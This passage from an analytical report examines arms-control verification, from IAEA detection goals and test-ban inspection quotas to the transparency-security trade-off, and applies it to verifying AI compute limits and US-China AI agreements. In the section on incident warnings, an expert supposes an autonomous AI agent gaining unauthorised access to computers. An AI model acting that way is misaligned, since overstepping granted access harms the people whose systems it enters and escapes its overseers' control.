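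If no alarm is raised, even the suspicious government should lower its estimate from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. But governments do not always reason this way. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, according to SIPRI, some American politicians took the lack of evidence that Moscow was deploying missiles on a large scale as a sign that it was about to do so.

SIPRI doubts for this reason that verification can create trust where none exists. It describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers, only one of whom they could watch closely. Both workers produced the same amount, but nearly all the students considered the one they had not been watching more trustworthy, since the other might have worked only because someone was looking. The four-part test does not require A to trust B's motives, but A must be willing to let evidence change its mind, or no amount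 of inspection will satisfy it.

### Finding it in time

Suppose B needs 120 days to complete a forbidden activity and A needs 30 days to respond. A must discover the activity by day 90 to respond in time. If A discovers it on day 100, the response is ready on day 130, ten days after B has finished. If analysts need 20 days to interpret what inspectors bring back, the inspectors must collect the evidence by day 70.

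Counting late discoveries can make an agreement look stronger than it is. If monitors have a 40 per cent chance of finding the activity in each 30-day period, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding it within 120 days but only a 78 per cent chance of finding it within 90. When G is 40 and L is 10, p has to exceed 0.8. The agreement seems to pass if p is measured over 120 days, but it fails over the 90 days that matter.

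An AI model may begin to cause harm as soon as its training ends. Daley notes that if monitors detect a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

The IAEA quantifies timely detection. It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It then estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The table combines these figures with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. The 2022 edition gives the same quantities and conversion times.

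| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

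The IAEA estimated in June 2025 that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Such uranium falls into the one-month category, which helps explain why the US government cares so much about where it is.

The goals are cautious because the conversion times assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. Most states would take longer. But the goals are also lenient, because a state that met these assumptions and had the material in metal form could turn it into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, well before a monthly inspection. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon, but other governments might still have very little time to respond.

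The 2001 glossary allows longer intervals for states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The agency has since moved towards planning inspections country by country, based on the technical routes each state could use to obtain material for a bomb.

### Adequate and effective verification

Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that the need for inspection grows as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden warheads add 0.2 per cent to an arsenal of 5,000 but 20 per cent to an arsenal of 50, so deep cuts raise G in the detection condition. States could therefore make the first cuts with little inspection and add more inspection as they cut further. If they tried to abolish nuclear weapons, even a few hidden warheads could be decisive, and the inspections needed to rule them out might be more than any state would tolerate.

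SIPRI considers Wiesner's model misleading as a general rule. Both superpowers demanded stricter verification in 1985 than in 1961, although they had far more weapons and, under the model, should have demanded less. SIPRI thinks suspicion rises and falls with the number of weapons, whereas Wiesner assumed it stays the same throughout disarmament.

This objection shows that Wiesner's curve predicts politics badly, but it does not refute his arithmetic, because a hidden warhead matters more in a small arsenal whether or not politicians notice. The curve fits later events better. The treaties of 1987 and 1991, which reduced Soviet and American missile forces, came with far more intrusive inspections than the ceilings of the 1970s, even though relations between the two countries were improving.

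In the 1970s, American officials called their verification standard "adequate". Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said in 1979 that the United States had to be able to identify, in time to respond, any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk. Under this standard, small violations could go unnoticed as long as they didn't change the military balance.

According to a declassified paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, officials judged the measures of 1972 and 1974 adequate largely based on their experience monitoring an older generation of weapons in the late 1960s. A standard based on what a violation would achieve has to change as weapons change.

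The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that adequate verification must guard against small breaches that could add up to a change in the military balance. If each breach adds 2 per cent to B's forces and A responds only to increases of 10 per cent, B can add 8 per cent in four steps without provoking a response. A can avoid this by counting violations together, but then it has to investigate minor ones.

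The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification and said that arms control agreements had to leave much less room for ambiguity. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, said in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Brown had asked for almost the same thing, but Reagan's officials wanted more inspections on Soviet territory and were less willing to give Moscow the benefit of the doubt. In 1992 the first Bush administration added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations, which addressed the worry about small breaches.

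Both standards depend on a judgement about which violations matter, and that judgement can be wrong. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admitted that the ban on biological weapons was hard to verify. It considered the ban acceptable anyway, because it thought such weapons were of doubtful use and would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers. If G had been as small as the agency assumed, weak checks would have been justified. But the size of the secret Soviet programme suggests that Soviet leaders valued the weapons much more than US leaders did.

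### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s show how two governments can accept different levels of risk from the same technical problem. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked to inspect every unidentified tremor and later settled on a quota of 20 a year. The Soviet Union at first refused all inspections.

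In late 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. He thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy replied, in a letter published by the American Presidency Project, that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already a substantial reduction from the 12 to 20 Washington had previously insisted on.

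By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections and Khrushchev was offering three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the diplomatic records, notes that Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many they needed. SIPRI adds that the Americans had a secret fallback figure of six, and that a growing number of American experts thought three would be enough to deter violations. The Soviets had also suggested placing unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes, in the states that joined the ban. Compromising on five inspections would not have settled everything, because the two governments still disagreed about how inspections would work.

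Negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, and the two sides reached agreement after 12 days of talks in Moscow. They signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water on 5 August 1963. Both sides kept testing underground for decades.

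The Americans had called the number of inspections a technical question, and the Soviets a political one. An example with invented figures shows why both were partly right. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site. Three inspections would give them a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would give them a 55 per cent chance.

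Whether this is enough depends on G and L. If the violator would gain as much from a secret series of tests as it would lose from exposure, p has to exceed 0.5, so seven inspections are enough and three are not. If it would gain only a third as much as it would lose, p has to exceed 0.25, and three are enough. If it would gain nine times as much, even seven are far too few. Seismologists can estimate the chance of detection, but they cannot say how much another bomb design is worth to Moscow or how much risk Americans should accept.

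Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of nuclear verification, reaches the same conclusion from the historical record. As Daley summarises her argument, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and monitoring technology alone does not determine what counts as adequate. In the test-ban debate, both sides argued over decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity in secret. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and said any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters stressed the difficulty and what a state would risk if caught.

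Politicians can also set a verification standard to prevent an agreement. SIPRI cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first SALT talks, who wrote that Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a negotiator may have to satisfy the most doubtful senators whose votes he needs, even if his own experts would accept less verification.

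Soviet negotiators avoided the question by asking for the promise first. In 1946 the United States wanted working controls in place before it gave up its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban before it discussed controls. Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin later compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. According to SIPRI, the American reply was that hunters should first make sure they can preserve the skin. As late as the 1980s a Soviet military journal argued that if states promised not to use nuclear weapons first and not to use force, they would no longer need to monitor one another. That would replace verification with an unverifiable promise, the kind that most needs checking.

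### How far evidence narrows the choice

Evidence still matters when the choice is political. Daley points out that instruments have known detection limits, evasion has costs, and experts can measure how often false alarms occur. In the test-ban example, suppose better seismographs let analysts rule out 25 of the 50 tremors as earthquakes. Three inspections would then have a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret test, compared with 55 per cent for seven inspections before. Someone who had called for seven because 55 per cent was enough would have little reason to reject three.

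Something similar happened in the real negotiations, where the United States became more flexible on inspections largely because, according to SIPRI, its own monitoring technology had improved. Better evidence did not settle the disagreement over inspections in 1963, but it helped to reduce the American demand for them.

Evidence is most useful when governments state their standard before they see the results. They can specify the smallest violation that matters, the chance of detection they want and the time they need to respond. Experts can then test whether a proposed system meets those requirements. A critic who imagines a new way to cheat has to show that it would work often enough, and gain the cheater enough, for the system to fail them. Without a stated standard, the critic can treat any conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

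Joint tests can help settle such arguments in advance. An international panel called the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI would need much faster cycles of development and testing. He suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies begin testing what monitoring systems can detect, how quickly they give warning and what secrets they leak, before governments commit to positions in treaty talks.

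A limit on training compute would raise the same questions as the test ban. Governments would have to decide how large a secret run the system must detect, with what probability and how soon. They would also have to decide how to count a run that a developer splits between several sites. Tests could show what each answer would require, but Washington and Beijing might still choose different ones. Daley warns that a government that wants more certainty will usually have to ask for more access, which gives its rival more reason to fear spying.

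## What inspectors learn besides compliance

An inspector who enters a missile base to count launchers also sees the fences, the guard posts and the condition of the equipment. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this extra information is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go anywhere. States usually refuse because that access can also show a rival where to strike.

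### The transparency-security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A wants to keep state B from building new weapons. In each period, A attacks B, arms itself, or offers B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to arm in secret. Monitoring makes A more likely to notice secret arming, but it may also improve A's chances in a war.

A deal therefore needs enough transparency that B expects to be worse off if it cheats, and enough security that A would not prefer to attack using what it has learned. Suppose B could equally well hide a forbidden weapon at any of ten sites. A must inspect eight of them to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. Suppose also that each visit raises A's chance of winning a war by 3 percentage points, and that A would attack if its total gain exceeded 20 points. B can safely allow only six visits, so there is no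 deal. If inspectors learned less at each site, so that each visit added only 2 points, eight visits would add 16 and a deal would be possible.

The trade-off is a commitment problem, because A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. This result assumes that complete access would make detection certain, which is reasonable for battleships but doubtful for activities that leave few traces for even on-site inspectors to find.

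The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick and close to other secrets. Plants that make bomb material are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. But turning the material into a weapon takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives work, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases to check for it. Coe and Vaynman think this helps explain why the 2015 nuclear deal monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants much more closely than its bases.

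### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons while the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspection requests would endanger the regime. Their fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

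Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever inspectors found.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and governments never agreed on such limits. British officials worried that inspectors would discover how low their stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". From that discovery, France would have realised that Britain could do little to honour its guarantee under the Locarno treaty.

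The talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty are the best evidence for the theory, because the same two countries negotiated over the same missiles twice. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit to identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

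The Soviet leadership had also changed by then. Mikhail Gorbachev's Politburo decided that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. So the danger of an inspection depends partly on who judges it. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible.

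The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. This figure shows how much the cases matter, but not how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

### Telling uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look exposes more secrets when integration is high.

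| Technology | Can outsiders tell its uses apart? | How widely do people use it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos since about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check, with inspections later |
| Warships between the wars | Yes | Widely | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel plants | No | Narrowly | Regular international inspections |
| Biological laboratories | No | Widely | A ban without verification |
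| AI data centres | The buildings are visible, but their use is not | Widely | No agreed limits |

Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think this change mattered more than better satellites, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasise the satellites. Both probably helped, since analysts needed to see a silo and recognise it.

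Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and found five, including drones and cyber weapons, that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. States had agreed on almost no limits for these five. Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves, and other causes may have helped prevent agreement, but the pattern fits their theory well.

### Biological weapons

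The Biological Weapons Convention is the only partial exception among the five, and it has no verification regime. As Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes. Even direct access may leave doubt. When American and British experts toured four Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they saw large fermenters and other suspicious equipment, for which their hosts gave innocent explanations.

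The convention lacked inspectors partly because of the technology, but also because in 1972 the Soviet Union still opposed on-site inspection and Washington was willing to accept weak checks. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. Daley attributes its failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would put secrets at risk without making cheating much easier to detect. Weeks later, the New York Times reported that American agencies had carried out secret biodefence projects, including tests of a model germ bomb. Inspectors might have found these projects and doubted that they were defensive.

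### Where data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They think that only the code could distinguish military systems from civilian ones, and that states will refuse to reveal it. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

Their argument is stronger for AI in weapons than for large training runs. Daley places training clusters between silos and laboratories because they are large and visible but may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think that states could verify rules on data centres after perhaps five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify.

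Baker is fairly optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy sites were, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear bases were, so he thinks governments could also disclose the locations of data centres. But Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology is isolated from other activities. Data centres have many more uses, so the nuclear precedent is less reassuring about what happens inside them.

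### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that secrecy and doubt could reinforce each other in an AI agreement:

1. B fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what A can see.
2. A has less evidence and remains unsure whether B is complying.
3. Sceptics in A's government and legislature cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes B more afraid of leaks.

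Better monitoring software could make an AI agreement harder to reach, because it could reveal more than compliance. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also combine monitoring data with power use, satellite images and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's development schedule. The inspected party must also consider what future software might extract from records the inspector has stored.

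The research Daley cites supports individual steps of the loop, but he does not show that the whole loop operates or how strong it is. Even if it does operate, A's demands may level off. Suppose A asks for one extra unit of access, and B, out of fear, withholds half a unit elsewhere, which A then asks for too. If this pattern repeats, A's demands total 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 units. They grow without limit only if B withholds at least as much each time as A has just asked for.

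The United States reduced its demands for inspections in both the test-ban and INF talks, which is some evidence that the loop can stop. Daley's argument is a plausible warning about how talks could fail, but it doesn't show that they must.

Negotiators could interrupt the loop at several points. They could use equipment that reveals less to reduce B's fear, agree on a standard before sceptics can raise it, or give A more access only when something looks wrong. Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not end it, because some leakage is unavoidable.

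### Covers, sensors and proofs

Under managed access, inspectors enter a site, but the host may cover or remove anything unrelated to the agreement. New START allowed each side to cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. The two countries conducted more than 300 inspections under the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similar protection during challenge inspections, which a state can request at short notice if it suspects another of cheating, but no state has ever requested one.

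*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as possible now, although they need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include short-notice visits and taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. Covers would protect some secrets in a data centre, but inspectors still could not see what the chips were computing.

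An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows inspectors only the answer they need, such as yes or no. INF Treaty inspectors used a simpler device with a similar purpose. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which looked like it from outside and carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors used the device to distinguish the two missiles by their neutron emissions. Even limited measurements caused disputes. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent three missiles out of the monitored factory without an X-ray scan because the two sides had not settled how to operate the scanner.

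Britain and Norway jointly built a barrier that would show a green or red light depending on whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium. Building it together addresses the inspectors' fear that the host would rig the device and the host's fear that inspectors would use it to spy. The two countries were friendly and used harmless substitutes for warheads in their exercises, so the work showed that a barrier could be built but not that rivals would trust it.

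Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if inspectors may keep asking questions. If they can ask whether a training job exceeded any size they choose, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. An agreement should therefore specify the question inspectors may ask, as well as limit the answer to yes or no.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes data-centre equipment that both sides could trust. Taps on every cable out of a cluster would compute hashes, short codes that change if the data change. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular hash for examination in a secure facility. The host could not substitute other data without changing the hash. The design is still schematic. Harack and colleagues similarly propose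 a data centre that both sides have verified, where software would check sensitive records without showing them to either government.

Cryptography could in principle reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that full cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds for one query to a model with billions of parameters. The paper's faster method commits the operator to a record of the computation and checks a few randomly chosen entries, so it gives statistical evidence instead of a full proof. It also covers only the use of a finished model, and a large training run involves far more computation than a single query. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026)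 notes that there are theoretical limits on how quickly some computations can be checked, even when privacy does not matter.

Daley wants any monitoring system to have filterability, his term for being able to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. Vaynman had raised the underlying issue in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which is whether the inspected state can confirm for itself that information is controlled. Under Daley's version, B could check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley would also test what the monitors could learn by repeating questions or combining the answers with other data. He cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filterability would hold against a hostile state.

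Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing secrets. The disagreement is hard to settle from technical surveys alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, compares ways to monitor chips but deliberately excludes commercial and sovereignty concerns, which may determine whether a government allows the equipment in.

### A cluster below the threshold

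Suppose B promises that no training job on a declared cluster will exceed 10^26 FLOP. The cluster has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the whole cluster would take about 58 days to reach the limit. A only wants to know whether any job exceeded it.

| Method | Evidence about the limit | What else A could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the chips | The shortest time in which the cluster could reach the limit | Its location, layout and equipment, and how quickly B could expand its computing |
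| Metering electricity | How long the chips were busy | Outages, busy periods and the rhythm of experiments |
| Reading the full job records | The recorded size of each job | Training methods, customers and possibly military work |
| Tapping the network and checking samples | Whether the samples match the declared work | Traffic patterns, and the contents of samples if the secure facility leaks |
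| Getting signed reports from the chips | Which approved programs ran | When programs ran and how often B changed them |
| Checking a zero-knowledge proof | Whether each declared job stayed below the limit | The number and timing of jobs, unless B proves one statement about all of them |

Inspection methods that reveal less often leave more doubt about compliance. Even at full speed, the cluster would need 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a meter showing less than 23 days of total activity would prove that no job had reached that level. But a commercial cluster is busy most of the year, and the meter reading could be the same for one large job as for a hundred small ones. The job records could show the size of each job, but they would reveal the most, and A would still need to know that B had not altered them.

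Signed reports would come from a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, explains that this area lets outsiders verify the code while keeping the data private. Both sides would have to trust the chip, which is difficult if one of them made it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid revealing the data, but they cannot by themselves show that B declared every job. B could also stop a large job halfway and declare the rest as a new one, so A would need evidence of how jobs were connected.

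A and B could start with chip counts and electricity readings, and use network samples to check the declared jobs. A joint panel would see detailed records only if the samples did not match those jobs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), another MIRI paper, proposes a similar system, which operators could add to existing data centres without needing chips that both sides trust. The LessWrong version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, recommends that the two sides first test which faults cause false alarms. They would then agree on how much more B must disclose at each stage of an investigation, which would continue until the evidence showed either a technical error or deliberate cheating.

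## Promises already made about AI

Governments and AI companies have made promises about AI that include keeping humans in charge of weapons and hiring outside auditors. The table sorts these promises by what an outsider could see and shows which part of the four-part test (evidence, detection, time and response) each does worst on.

| Promise | What an outsider could see | Weakest part of the test |
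|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (US and China, 2024) | Almost nothing before a launch | Evidence |
| Human involvement in military decisions (US and China, 2026) | Almost nothing before an attack | Evidence |
| Warnings of AI incidents (US and China, 2026) | Harm to victims abroad, but rarely an accident inside a laboratory | Time |
| A pause if safeguards are inadequate (Anthropic, 2023–2026) | Changes to the written policy | Response |
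| Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (six US companies, 2026) | Whether the auditor and the committee exist | Response |

### Human control of weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, called this the only concrete understanding they had reached on the subject.

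The statement covers only the decision itself. Both countries may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, estimate damage or recommend targets, so a president could have the final say and still depend on a computer for everything he knew about an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and want the two governments to agree on red lines instead.

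The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 covers more military decisions, but its meaning is less clear. Bessent described the promise in three ways in one television interview (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said that a human must be involved in launching any major operation, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Suppose a general orders an invasion and thousands of drones then choose their own targets. This would keep the promise about launching operations, because a human started the invasion, but break the promise about "any military decisions", because the drones made some without a human. Whether it would break the promise about major actions depends on whether a drone strike counts as one.

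The Chinese account is even more general. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the same remark from Xinhua, with no reference to military decisions. Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He may have been repeating a general policy that Bessent understood as a specific promise. If China used an autonomous weapon, it could say it had never accepted Bessent's version.

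Loose wording has undermined arms control before. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban technically allowed.

Even with better wording, outsiders would have little evidence of whether these promises were kept. A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program launched it. As Lamberth and Scharre point out, an observer may see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that uses them. The armed forces keep the records of who approved a strike, and they have strong reasons to keep them secret.

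A human can also take part without using much judgement. An officer who approves 600 computer-selected targets in an hour has six seconds for each. A rival could not easily distinguish this officer from one who studied every target. It might suspect automation if a counterattack came faster than any person could have ordered it, but by then the fighting would have started. It could learn the truth earlier from a defector or a leaked manual, but no government can count on getting either.

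Domestic law could make such promises somewhat firmer. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US military's use of AI, but Congress has not passed them. American legislators and courts could enforce such a law, but it would give Washington no information about Chinese practice. Both bills also compete with plans for more automation. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

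### Rules about what outsiders can see

Lamberth and Scharre think states could verify limits on some military uses of AI. The most direct method they consider is to let foreign inspectors examine the software. But a state could install different software as soon as the inspectors left, much faster than it could build another missile. Devices that monitored the software continuously would detect the change, but they could also cause dangerous false alarms. If a state made an innocent update just before a conflict, its rival might conclude that the state had broken the agreement and was preparing to attack. Another method is to store the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite.

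Their second method restricts physical features such as size, range and payload instead of software. Governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including those that a human steers. The ban would cover some weapons that worry nobody, but inspectors would not have to determine how a drone makes decisions. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. The same method could partly replace the Lima statement. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft and submarines would apply to vehicles that satellites and inspectors can examine, although it would not reveal how presidents make decisions.

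States could also regulate how AI systems behave, much as earlier rules restricted the bombing of cities without banning bombers. Outsiders can observe some battlefield behaviour, but usually only after the first violation. The fourth method restricts the computing hardware that AI systems need.

Accidents would be a problem for any rule about behaviour in war. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A fault in a drone's software could have the same effect. Lamberth and Scharre also cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

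The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The experts' working text has called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase can apply to many kinds of weapon, but it doesn't specify anything an inspector could measure. The convention's members also decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty that most members want. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opponents.

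A protocol to the same convention has banned blinding lasers since 1995. It prohibits lasers designed specifically to blind people but does not limit their power, so compliance depends on intent. States have kept to it, which is some evidence that unverifiable bans can work. But Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of little military value, and many armed forces expect AI to transform war.

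### Warnings of AI incidents

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they formally established the dialogue and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the White House and China's State Council published. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". The American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American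 term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The difference in terms hardly matters in practice, but it shows that two governments can publish accounts of the same agreement that differ even on what to call its subject.

Both texts left the channel's working rules open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger its use and what each side would tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected warnings when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.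 His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The governments also did not name the people who would send and receive the warnings. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington treated them as a way to manage risk. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in 2026 Bessent arranged the new dialogue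 with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. If the dialogue depends on these two officials, it could also end when they leave office.

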